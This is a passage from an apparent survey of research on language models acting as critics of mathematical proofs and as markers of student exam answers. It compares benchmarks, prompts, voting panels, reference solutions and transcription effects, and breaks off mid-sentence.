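Unlike Olympiad problems, which have short statements and use familiar tools, research papers are longer and depend on results and conventions that a critic may not know. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics preprints with 109 errors, each in a particular lemma or theorem, that the papers' authors later disclosed. After eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, pseudo-formalization missed fewer of the errors than direct prompting, but both still missed roughly 40%. Both also raised several other objections per paper, some of which may be correct because the labels include only the errors that authors disclosed.

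A smaller test used First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems from their own research and experts referee the proofs that AI systems submit. The test was limited to 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, containing 24 errors in total. In a single run with GPT-5.5, pseudo-formalization found 66% of the errors and direct prompting found 54%. About three quarters of the objections were correct with either method. The gap is about three errors, which is at most weak evidence that pseudo-formalization finds more.

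Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, used 21 proofs from an earlier round of First Proof, 11 valid and 10 invalid. Sun's critic must write out a fuller derivation of every step and separate what the proof has established from outside theorems, each of which needs a proof or a precise source. It accepts the proof only if every step survives, and it must re-examine any flaw it finds before rejecting the proof. It also rejects a proof if its checking stops making progress. For comparison, Sun had GPT-5.4 judge whole proofs and had a coding-agent version of the same model check them sentence by sentence.

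| Critic | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) | Right verdicts (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 | 16 |
| Sentence by sentence | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Sun's strict critic | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The figures are averages over three trials. The strict critic was the only one to reject every invalid proof, but the much simpler sentence-by-sentence reading gave as many correct verdicts. The two differ by one valid and one invalid proof, too few to say that either is better. The strict critic would suit someone who needs to avoid accepting a false proof and doesn't mind rejecting some valid ones.

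Sun attributes the critic's three wrong rejections to conventions that experts leave unstated. Two of the rejected proofs divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem calls positive semidefinite. Such a matrix may have zeros on its diagonal, and then the division fails. Specialists assume, without saying so, that the matrices in this setting have positive diagonals. The critic correctly found a gap in the proofs as written but didn't account for this convention. Under Hard2Verify's rule on unsupported claims, a human grader who didn't know the convention might well have rejected the step too.

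The critics may also have already seen the answers. First Proof's solutions and expert comments are public, so Sun discarded any run whose logs showed that the model had come across them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, judged all 21 proofs correctly. Sun suspects that its training included material about these proofs, but the experiment can't rule out that the model was the best critic or had the best prompt.

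## Small and large critics grading whole proofs: prompts, repeats and panels

A person checking a proof often needs to know only whether the whole proof is correct. In April 2026, Naik and colleagues tested how large a critic must be to judge this reliably. They compared two frontier models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with four smaller open models: gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5 with 35 and 122 billion.

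The proofs came from three collections, IMO-GradingBench, ProofArena and ProofBench (unrelated to ProcessBench). All three contain language models' attempts at Olympiad-level problems, graded by human experts. IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench use the Olympiad's scale from 0 to 7, and Naik and colleagues counted only a 7 as correct. The critics received the problem and the proof, but no reference solution or marking scheme.

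Averaged over collections and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting, a modest gap given the difference in scale. Self-consistency differed more, with smaller critics up to 25% less likely to return the same verdict three times. Nearly all of the accuracy gap came from flawed proofs. On average, the small critics' detection rate was 13.3 points lower than the frontier critics', while acceptance rates for correct proofs differed by 1.1 points.

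The wording of the prompt could matter more than the choice of critic. Naik and colleagues tried an open-ended prompt, one based on a grading rubric, and a strict one that required a step-by-step check. The strict prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, the largest drop of any critic. Most critics caught nearly every flawed proof with that prompt, so GPT-5.2's acceptance rate for correct proofs must have fallen by around 50 points or more.

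Naik and colleagues suspect that grading a proof step by step hides its overall structure, which can show that an apparent problem in one step is not a real one. On Hard2Verify, though, critics were more lenient when they labelled every step, so the strict prompt's severity may matter more than its step-by-step format.

### Two ways to accept a flawed proof

Naik and colleagues read the reviews of flawed proofs that critics had accepted and found two common failures. In the first, the critic repeats the faulty reasoning. For example, one proof combined inequalities in an invalid way, and gpt-oss-120B reproduced the argument in its review and approved it. (A simple mistake of this kind is to conclude from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d.)

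In the second, the critic silently repairs the proof. The case analysis in another proof was incomplete, and gpt-oss-120B invented the missing justification instead of reporting the gap. The tests with deleted steps suggested that more mathematical skill may not prevent this.

The researchers then searched for prompts that would counter these failures:

1. GPT-5 Mini, with access to the reference solution and the marking scheme, described the error in each of 140 flawed proofs from IMO-GradingBench.
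2. Claude Code, a coding agent, wrote prompts for gpt-oss-120B and kept revising them, with the aim that at least one prompt would expose the error in each proof.
3. A separate call to gpt-oss-120B decided whether the critic's objection matched GPT-5 Mini's description.

The search produced 12 prompts that together exposed 137 of the 140 errors. One prompt has the critic check, for every "therefore", which premises the conclusion needs, and this caught the invalid inequalities. Another uses the critic's habit of repairing proofs by telling it to look for changes that would fix the proof, and to reject the proof if it needs any. Even the strictest prompt exposed only 108 errors on its own.

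### Twelve calls, eight prompts

These prompts are too strict to use as they are, because some reject more than a third of correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore ran a second search for the highest balanced accuracy on the same 140 flawed proofs and 60 correct ones. They used another 400 proofs to choose among the best candidates.

The resulting panel makes 12 calls to the same model. Five use one general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt. For example, one specialised call compares what the proof establishes with what the problem asks for, and another checks the conditions of every theorem the proof cites. The panel accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

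A threshold above one half suits lenient critics. Suppose each call independently accepts a certain flawed proof half the time and a certain correct one 85% of the time. If a proof passes only when at least 8 of 12 calls accept it, the flawed proof passes 19% of the time and the correct one 98%, so both kinds of mistake are rarer than with a single call.

Real calls to one model aren't independent, and varying the prompts helped here. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times gave lower balanced accuracy and self-consistency than the varied panel, even though Naik and colleagues chose the best threshold for the repeated prompt after seeing the results. Their explanation is that when a critic's verdict on a proof is unstable, it is unstable in every identical call, so the count keeps crossing the threshold. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt did about as well as an ordinary prompt.

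The panel improved all four open critics. The largest change was for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench, where balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. With the panel, its balanced accuracy was higher than that of both frontier critics on ProofBench and matched theirs on ProofArena. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B with the panel accepted 86% of the correct proofs and caught 86% of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting caught 95% of the flawed ones.

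### Do small critics already have the ability?

Naik and colleagues conclude that small critics already have most of the mathematical ability they need, but that ordinary prompts fail to bring it out. Their main evidence, the 137 errors out of 140, is weaker than it looks.

It counts an error as found if the critic finds it with any of the 12 prompts, and the search kept revising those prompts against these same 140 proofs. Despite an instruction to keep the prompts general, some appear to contain hints from the proofs, which leave a critic less to work out for itself. One prompt warns about lemmas on splitting trees and gives star-shaped graphs as a counterexample, and another warns about number triples that a solver calls "primitive" without checking.

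The descriptions of the errors are also uncertain, because they came from GPT-5 Mini and the researchers inspected only 15 of them. Even if all 15 were right, up to about 18% of the full set could be wrong (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The 12 prompts also carried over better to some models than to others. With them, gpt-oss-20B found errors in 137 of the 140 proofs, but Qwen3.5-35B found errors in only 90. About 85% of these objections matched the error that GPT-5 Mini had described, or roughly 117 proofs for gpt-oss-20B and 76 for Qwen3.5-35B. Even with 12 attempts per proof, Qwen3.5-35B, the critic that gained most from the panel, identified the described error in little more than half of the proofs.

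The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. The introduction lists 5 missed errors, but the main text lists 3. The abstract puts the largest gain in balanced accuracy at 9.1%, but Qwen's gain on ProofBench was 9.7 points. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

The practical result is better supported than the explanation. The researchers tuned the panel only on gpt-oss-120B and mostly with proofs from one collection, yet it helped other models on the other collections as well. But they used the panel only with the open critics. A small critic with 12 specialised calls can match a frontier critic with one ordinary call, but the frontier critics might pull ahead again if they used the panel too.

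### Cheap critics with a reference solution

Twelve calls to a small model can cost less than one call to a large one. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, August 2026) compared critics on cost and accuracy, using IMO-GradingBench. The critics received the reference solution but not the marking scheme. A proof passed if it scored at least 6 out of 7.

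On a sample of 200 proofs, two cheap critics, gpt-oss-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 87.5% and 86.0% of the time. Two frontier critics, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed 85.5% and 84.0% of the time. The sample was too small to rank these four, but it's unlikely that either cheap critic was more than 5 points worse than the frontier ones. A third cheap critic, Gemma-4-31B, was measurably worse than the frontier critics, at 79.5%. Grading the sample cost $0.32 with gpt-oss-120B and $32.45 with Opus.

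Grayzel attributes the lack of a gap between cheap and frontier critics to the reference solution, which leaves the critic less to work out. That fits the gains from human references on finance questions. The two proof studies also differ in other ways, including reasoning effort. Grayzel ran gpt-oss-120B at its highest reasoning setting, which had raised its agreement from 72% to 84% on an earlier sample, while Naik and colleagues used high reasoning for open critics only in a side experiment.

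Grayzel then had the three cheap critics grade all 1,000 proofs in the collection. Human graders had passed 341 of them. The acceptance and detection rates below are calculated from the published figures.

| Critic or rule | Agreement | Acceptance | Detection | Balanced accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 85.8% | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 84.2% | 88.9% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 0.67 |
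| Gemma-4-31B | 80.1% | 95.3% | 72.2% | 83.8% | 0.60 |
| Majority of the three | 86.3% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 87.5% | 0.71 |
| All three must pass it | 87.9% | 77.7% | 93.2% | 85.4% | 0.73 |

Requiring all three to pass a proof gives the highest agreement, partly because two thirds of the proofs are flawed and a strict rule does well on those, but the majority vote has the highest balanced accuracy. The strict rule wrongly passed 45 proofs and wrongly failed 76, while the majority vote wrongly passed 107 and wrongly failed 30. Someone collecting proofs to train a solver might therefore prefer the strict rule, while someone who doesn't want to lose a rare correct proof might prefer the majority vote.

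Grayzel had predicted that the strict rule would beat the others on 600 proofs set aside to test this, but it tied with them. The trade-off between the two kinds of mistake reappeared on those proofs and on ProofBench, but the ranking of the critics did not hold. On ProofBench, Gemma went from last of the three to first, with a kappa of 0.73, and DeepSeek went from first to last, with 0.61. Picking a cheap critic because it ranked first on one collection is therefore risky.

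When gpt-oss-120B graded the same 200 proofs four times, its agreement ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. The first comparison with the frontier critics had used its best run, though its four-run average was still close to Opus's. Repeats also helped here when a proof passed only if all three runs passed it, which gave 88.8% agreement, compared with 85.1% for an average single run. As on Hard2Verify, a majority vote didn't help, giving 84.7% over the same three runs.

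### When the critic and the grader disagree

The strict rule's verdict differed from the human graders' on 121 of the 1,000 proofs. To find out which verdicts were right, Grayzel had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade 40 of the 121 without seeing either verdict. It agreed with the critics on 18 (45%) and with the humans on 22.

Wrongly passed proofs made up a larger share of the sample than of the full set. Adjusting for that raises the critics' share to about 48%, though with 40 proofs the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. GPT-5.5 is also not an authority on what a human grader should have decided. It often accepted the outline of a proof and based its verdict on one technical question that two careful human graders could answer differently, such as whether an Olympiad contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

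The scoring scale accounts for another part of the disagreement. The human graders used every score from 0 to 7, but the prompt allowed critics only 0, 1, 6 and 7. For a proof worth 4 or 5 points, the nearest score a critic can give is 6, which is a pass, while a human's 4 or 5 is a fail. A critic and a human can therefore be counted as disagreeing even when they rate the proof's quality the same.

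Of the 45 wrongly passed proofs, 32 had a human score of 4 or 5. The coarse scale could explain those 32, which are about a quarter of all 121 disagreements. It can't explain the 76 proofs that the human graders passed and the critics failed. It may not explain all 32 either, because when GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that a wrongly passed proof should fail, it gave a 0 or a 1, which suggests that it rated the proof much lower than the human did.

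### Partial credit

A critic that can use the whole scale might avoid this problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 435 proofs for testing such critics. Three reasoning models from 2025 wrote the proofs, and five experts scored them from 0 to 7. When two experts scored the same proof, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

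Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a marking scheme for each problem from the reference solutions. A typical scheme gives points for parts of the proof, such as 2 for a key idea and 2 for a lemma, and caps the score if a certain part fails. The table shows how many points, on average, each critic's score differed from the experts', depending on what the critic received besides the problem and the proof.

| Critic | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
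|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the information it receives, but that holds only because their table includes GPT-4o, the one critic that isn't a reasoning model. The other five are within 0.41 points of each other when given both documents, while the marking scheme alone improves each of them by at least 0.6 points. DeepSeek-R1 with a marking scheme was closer to the experts than o3 without one.

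Without either document, o3 overscored bad proofs, giving those in the 0–2 range an average of 1.7 points too many. It apparently couldn't tell how much progress a failed attempt had made toward a solution. But some of the marking scheme's benefit comes from o3 using the same scheme as the human graders. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme instead, its scores moved away from the experts', even though the experts had treated their scheme as a guide rather than a checklist.

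The best prompt wording again depended on the critic. o3 did best when the prompt allowed it to give equal credit for alternative approaches, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it required them to follow the grading scheme literally.

The best combination, which Ma and colleagues call ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five scores. It was off by 0.93 points on average, compared with 0.98 for a single run. They used it to pick the best of 16 proofs for each of 29 problems. Human graders gave the proofs it picked an average score of 4.14, compared with 2.48 for those picked by a critic that only answered "correct" or "incorrect". Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

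This comparison overstates the value of a finer scale, because the yes-or-no critic had neither the marking scheme nor the five runs. A finer scale should still help in choosing the best attempt, since a yes-or-no critic can't rank the proofs it accepts or those it rejects. In one example from Ma and colleagues, an expert and the scoring critic both gave a proof for a 2025 IMO problem 6 out of 7, while the yes-or-no critic rejected it over an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim. The score is more useful for choosing among attempts, but the rejection is the better answer if the goal is to check that every step is sound.

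### Planted errors

Newer critics still have trouble giving partial credit when the errors are subtle. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors worth a set number of points, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa that penalizes the square of the difference in points, so a critic that is 4 points off is penalized 16 times as much as one that is 1 point off.

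Two experts reached 0.76 with each other. None of the 14 critics in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme, and without them the best score was 0.53. Taking the most common grade from 16 runs improved on a single run by only about 5% in relative terms. (The runs used a setting that keeps a model's answers nearly the same each time, so there was little variety to exploit.)

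These results are evidence against using just any small critic, but they don't show that frontier critics are better. With the reference and the marking scheme, the inexpensive DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.64 over 16 runs and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.45. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.30, and its grades were 1.8 points too high on average. A planted error is probably harder to notice than a natural one, because the rest of the solution still matches the reference. The estimates are also rough, because they come from 48 solutions to six problems.

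Ospanov and colleagues got more out of the same critics by making them argue for every grade. The model first writes a justification for each grade from 0 to 7. It then acts as a judge and rates how fair one of these justifications is. At each round, the procedure picks the grade with the highest value of

average rating so far + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the number of the round, N is how often the judge has already rated that grade, and c sets how much to explore. The second term is large for grades with few ratings, so the procedure spends its effort on grades that look good or remain uncertain. With 16 rounds, agreement rose to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B and 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained almost nothing, at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't help where nobody knows the answer.

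### Reasoning before the grade

On ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, critics that reasoned at length did much better than those that didn't. The form of the reasoning also seems to matter when grading whole solutions. *Rethinking LLM Judges* compares several approaches on IMO-GradingBench and a set of graded solutions to Putnam competition problems. Letting the critic reason freely before scoring often made the scores less consistent and didn't significantly change their agreement with human grades. Giving the reasoning a fixed structure restored agreement and often improved it, most clearly for models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

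The most dependable approach was also one of the simplest, a single pass in which the critic explicitly compares the student's solution with a reference answer. It was among the top three approaches for all five models and the best for three of them. More elaborate procedures, including a debate between critics, consistently did worse than simpler ones. Ma and colleagues also found that a more elaborate procedure did not always help. When they split grading into two stages, first listing the errors and then giving a score, the average error of o4-mini fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but that of o3 rose from 0.96 to 1.07. An extra stage may help a weaker critic organise its work but give a stronger one a chance to build on an early mistake.

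No single approach was best for every problem. *Mixture of Graders* compares 13 approaches on the same two sets, and in 76% of cases the one that worked best on a problem wasn't the one that worked best overall. This is weak evidence that the best approach depends on the problem, because if all 13 were equally good and differed only by luck, any given one would fail to come first about 12 times in 13, or 92% of the time. Stronger evidence is that a small model, which learned to choose an approach from the problem and its reference solution, reduced the squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed approach.

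Another way to get reliable verdicts is to give the critic an easier question. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a test named BrokenArXiv, which asks solvers to prove claims that recent research has refuted. Any complete proof must be wrong, so the critic only has to classify whether the solver claimed a proof, admitted failure, called the statement false, or quietly changed it into something provable, without checking the mathematics. On 100 responses, the critic agreed with a human 95 times, and three of the five disagreements turned out to be the human's mistake. Replacing the critic with any of three others changed at most 3.1% of the verdicts.

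### Weighing the votes

The panels described so far give each vote the same weight, which wastes information if some members are much better than others. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) presents Weaver, a method that estimates how reliable each member is using almost no labelled data.

Let p be the share of answers that are right. Let a be the share of right answers that a given critic accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If two critics make their mistakes independently, then

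chance that both accept = p × a₁ × a₂ + (1 − p) × b₁ × b₂.

The left side can be counted from the verdicts alone. A labelled sample of about 1% of the questions gives an estimate of p. Enough critics give enough equations of this kind to estimate every a and b.

The estimates then become weights. Suppose that a good critic accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, while four poor critics each accept 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. The good critic rejects an answer and the other four accept it. If the answer was as likely as not to be right beforehand, its odds are now

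(0.1 / 0.8) × (0.6 / 0.5)⁴ ≈ 0.26,

a probability of about 21%. A majority vote would have accepted the answer by four to one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested Weaver, a method that gives critics different weights when combining their verdicts, using 33 open critics and reward models with up to 72 billion parameters. The task was to choose among 100 answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. Over four sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge, Weaver picked a right answer 87.7% of the time, while the most common answer was right 72.2% of the time. A plain average of ten highly ranked reward models picked a right answer 69.1% of the time, compared with 68.4% for taking the first answer. So weighting critics equally can add almost nothing, even when their verdicts hold enough information to do much better.

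These results concern final answers, and nobody checked the reasoning behind them. The method also assumes that critics make mistakes independently, so it treats agreement between them as a sign of accuracy. That assumption would be harder to defend for proofs. If several critics fill the same gap in a proof without flagging it, they agree because they share a weakness, but the method would rate them as more accurate. Even on final answers, the gains shrank as Saad-Falcon and colleagues added more critics, because the new ones tended to make the same mistakes on hard questions.

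Model graders can share mistakes on proofs, as they did at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that entered officially and scored 30 points out of 42, one above the gold-medal cut-off. A panel of models had approved all six of its proofs before submission, and a separate jury of models also graded them. The official graders gave four of the proofs full marks. They gave one point each to the other two, for Problems 3 and 6, although both the panel and the jury had given those proofs credit.

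## RealMath-Eval: marking students' exam answers

In nearly all the experiments so far, a language model wrote the solutions. Such solutions are easy to collect, but a critic that marks them well may not do as well on students' work. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of solution directly. The benchmark, released in June, contains 224 answers from high-school exams held in the autumn of 2025, with 16 students answering each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometric functions, sequences and derivatives. Language models wrote another 224 answers to the same problems, and experts marked both sets.

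The marking scheme is a reference answer with running totals. A line labelled "3 points" means that a student whose work is correct up to that line has earned 3 points in total. The critic received the problem, this scheme and a typed version of the student's answer, and reasoned about the answer before giving a mark.

| Critic | Students: exact mark | Students: off by 2 or more | Students: off by 5 or more | Models: exact mark | Models: off by 2 or more |
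|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 1.8% | 57.8% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 2.2% | 67.6% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 7.6% | 51.6% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 11.2% | 37.4% | 43.4% |

A second person marked 50 of the students' answers without seeing the first marks. The two people agreed exactly on 82% and never differed by two points or more. With only 50 answers, the true rate of such large differences could be as high as 6%, but that is far below the best critic's rate of 26.3%. The scheme is therefore clear enough for people to apply consistently, and the critics were not applying it the way people did.

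General strength was a poor guide to marking accuracy. GPT-5.2 did clearly worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus, although models that are better at solving problems are usually better at judging solutions too. But the comparison covers only four critics and one main prompt, and GPT-5.2 had also been unusually sensitive to prompt wording when Naik and colleagues had it grade proofs. DeepSeek-V3.2 was off by two or more almost as often on model-written answers as on students' answers, so most of its large errors were not specific to student work.

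The review process may also have favoured Gemini. While studying large disagreements, reviewers corrected expert marks and transcriptions they judged wrong, then ran the critics again on the affected answers. If they looked mainly at Gemini's disagreements, its score would have risen the most.

### Generous marks for flawed work

Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by two or more points. In 26, the disagreement was over how many points to deduct for a mistake, often because Gemini gave credit for work that followed from the mistake. In 20, Gemini was too lenient about a logical gap, much as critics on Hard2Verify were. The researchers attribute the other 18 errors to skipped steps or unusual layout.

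Four published examples, all from questions worth 14 points, illustrate this. In one, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. The expert gave 2 points. Gemini identified the mistake but gave 11 because it credited the later steps as sound work on the wrong function. In another, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before calling it geometric, and later lost a term from a sum. The expert gave 5 points, while Gemini identified both faults but gave 10.

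The two examples from the third group don't look much like confusion. One student found the right area for a triangle but left out the algebra that gives its sides. Gemini gave full marks, as if the student had done the algebra, while the expert gave 9. The other student wrote a fragment of a derivation. Gemini graded it as a complete alternative method and gave 7 points, while the expert gave 1. The critic's marks were too high in all four examples.

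These disagreements are partly about marking policy. The experts often refused credit for work built on a mistake, while Gemini applied "error carried forward". The prompt explained the running totals, but it also encouraged Gemini's approach with instructions to give partial credit and, at the end, to reward correct reasoning even if the presentation could be better.

Mao and colleagues tried other prompts, but none included an instruction for the critic to stop giving credit at the first serious error. When they asked Gemini to continue an unclear answer in the student's direction before marking it, the share of marks off by two or more rose from 28.7% to 33.9%. The share was 34.8% when they asked it to check every step separately and 31.2% when several copies voted.

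RealMath-Eval also showed the critics two marked answers to the same problem, one good and one poor. Exact agreement on students' answers stayed below 40% for both Qwen and Gemini. This suggests that the disagreement isn't only due to misunderstanding the marking policy, since marked examples give some idea of how strict the experts are. However, a very good answer and a very poor one give little guidance on how to mark one that is half right.

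Critics can also be too harsh. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, had six configurations of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mark about 28 scripts from a university exam in discrete mathematics. The first prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the critics took off too many points. After seeing this, the researchers wrote a second prompt that allowed more partial credit. It reduced the average error per question for all six configurations, from 2.2–2.5 points to 1.9–2.1.

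So a critic's leniency depends on how its instructions compare with the habits of the people it is meant to imitate. More generous marking didn't clearly improve the ranking of students. The highest correlation between a critic's exam totals and the human totals was only 0.58, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with the strict prompt. It fell to 0.34 with the generous prompt, though 28 students are too few to be confident that the ranking got worse.

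### Are students' errors harder for a model to follow?

A policy mismatch should affect model-written answers too, yet all four critics marked those more accurately. Different spreads of marks in the two sets may explain this, since a blank or perfect answer is easier to mark than a half-right one.

| Share of available points earned | Students' answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 26% | 30% |
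| More than 20%, up to 80% | 43% | 45% |
| More than 80% | 30% | 25% |

These differences are too small to explain much of the difference in agreement. The two columns would match if about 5% of the answers moved to a different band, which can change exact agreement by at most about 5 percentage points. Gemini's agreement differed by 30 points and Qwen's by 20. However, the middle band is wide, and the marks could be distributed differently within it.

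Mao and colleagues propose that students' errors are more varied than models' errors and harder for a language model to predict. To measure variety, they used a model that turns each passage containing an error into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The average distance from a passage to its nearest neighbours was 0.176 for students and 0.114 for models.

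Some of that difference comes from how the researchers built the two sets. Each problem has answers from 16 students, but only seven models wrote the 16 control answers, so most of them answered the same problem more than once. A model that tries a problem three times may well repeat a mistake. The researchers also chose the students' answers to cover a broad range of error types. When they removed the Qwen models, the remaining models' average distance rose from 65% to 85% of the students'. This could mean that a few models caused much of the clustering, but passages also tend to lie further apart in a smaller set.

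For predictability, they gave an 8-billion-parameter model an answer up to a certain step and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next token:

predictability of a step = highest probability given to any token that occurs in that step

The score for a passage was the highest value among its steps. It averaged 0.11 for students' errors and 0.33 for models' errors. But model-written passages could score higher just because they are longer, since a long step contains more tokens that might match and a long passage has more steps to take the maximum over.

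Perplexity, a more standard measure, uses every token in the step and is higher when the text is harder to predict. The students' steps were less predictable by this measure too, with a perplexity of 90 compared with 17 for the models' steps. When two other models made the predictions, the perplexities were 25 compared with 11 for one and 10.6 compared with 6.5 for the other.

Then the researchers had a model rewrite the students' steps in textbook style without changing the reasoning. Perplexity rose from 90 to 261. Mao and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning itself is unpredictable, because tidier wording didn't lower perplexity. But if the reasoning stayed the same, the change in wording nearly tripled perplexity, so the original difference can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

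Their general claim that students and models make different mistakes has some independent support. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models played students of different abilities on multiple-choice questions. The models' most popular wrong answer matched real students' on only about 31% to 47% of questions, modestly above chance. But this doesn't show that unusual mistakes are harder to mark. Mao and colleagues don't report whether critics mark the less predictable answers less accurately, which would test that.

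RealMath-Eval tested whether the way students presented their answers caused the marking errors. It took 72 student answers that Gemini had marked wrongly by two or more points, had a model rewrite them with standard notation and numbered steps, and asked Gemini to mark them again. Gemini was still off by two or more points on 64 of them. Some of the other eight might have improved without the rewriting, since a critic's mark can change from one run to the next.

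This rules out untidy notation and informal wording as the main cause of these errors, but not missing work, because the rewriting prompt required every omission to stay. The models that wrote the control answers were told to show clear reasoning and all necessary calculations. Students often leave out steps, and experts take off points for this, but a critic may fill in the missing steps itself. That would make students' answers harder to mark even if their mistakes were ordinary.

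Missing work probably doesn't explain the whole gap either. Even if Gemini had correctly marked the 18 answers with skipped steps or unusual layout, it would still have been off by two or more on about 21% of students' answers, compared with 12.8% of the models'.

### Errors in reading the handwriting

Only the students' answers went through handwriting recognition, clean-up by a language model and translation into English. People screened out messy scripts, and a model compared the typed text with the scans. Any remaining errors would make the critics look worse on students' answers only. The style test couldn't reveal these errors, because rewriting a faulty transcription keeps its errors.

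*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 513 handwritten homework solutions from a university course on electric circuits. A graduate teaching assistant marked the original handwriting, and GPT-5.1 marked transcriptions of it by experts and by several models. The table shows how often GPT-5.1's marks agreed with the experts', first on whether there was any mistake, then on the exact points deducted for each type of mistake.

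| Marker | Source of the text | Any mistake? | Exact deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Expert transcription | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.1% | 56.9% |
| Teaching assistant | Original handwriting | 83.6% | 81.3% |

A poor transcription lowered the critic's score on exact deductions by more than 17 points, but a transcription by Gemini 3 Pro barely lowered it. Even Gemini misread something in 38% of the solutions, but few of these errors affected the mark.

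*Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (Levine, Aenlle and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the opposite. Gemini 3 Flash judged about 95% of individual marking criteria correctly on photographed work from two university courses, and 87% of its errors came from misreading. However, many photographs were blurred or rotated, and the criteria were mostly easy to apply once the text was clear, so misreading was the main remaining source of error. Mistakes in the student's favour were 2.5 times as common as mistakes against the student. When the model couldn't read an answer, it sometimes invented text that resembled the reference solution.

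A model can also correct a student's mistake while transcribing it. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) told the model not to do this and found it in fewer than 2% of their samples. Transcription probably explains little of the difference in RealMath-Eval, given the screening, and it can't explain the published examples in which Gemini described the student's error correctly but deducted almost nothing for it.

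### Why an algebra study found 94% agreement

In 2025, Bhandari and Pardos compared critics with human labels on 18,000 worked answers to 20 college algebra questions (*Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*). Using a majority vote over ten runs, two small critics, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, agreed with the labels 94.5% and 93.1% of the time, and the larger GPT-4o agreed 91.9% of the time. About 44% of the answers were correct, so a critic that rejected every answer would have agreed with the labels only about 56% of the time. For GPT-4.1-mini, Cohen's kappa works out at 0.89.

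But six language models wrote these answers as stand-ins for students, a limitation that Bhandari and Pardos acknowledge. The critic received the answer and the correct result and only had to judge whether they matched, so it didn't mark any steps.

RealMath-Eval roughly shows how much each difference matters. With the problems and marking scheme unchanged, replacing students' answers with models' answers raised exact agreement from 38% to 58% for Qwen and 68% for Gemini. These figures are still about 27 to 37 points below the 94.5% in algebra. Most of that gap probably comes from the task, though the critics and problems also differ.

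An exact mark is harder to get right than a yes-or-no verdict because it combines many decisions. Suppose that a question has 14 points, and that a critic decides on each point separately and is right 93.3% of the time. Then

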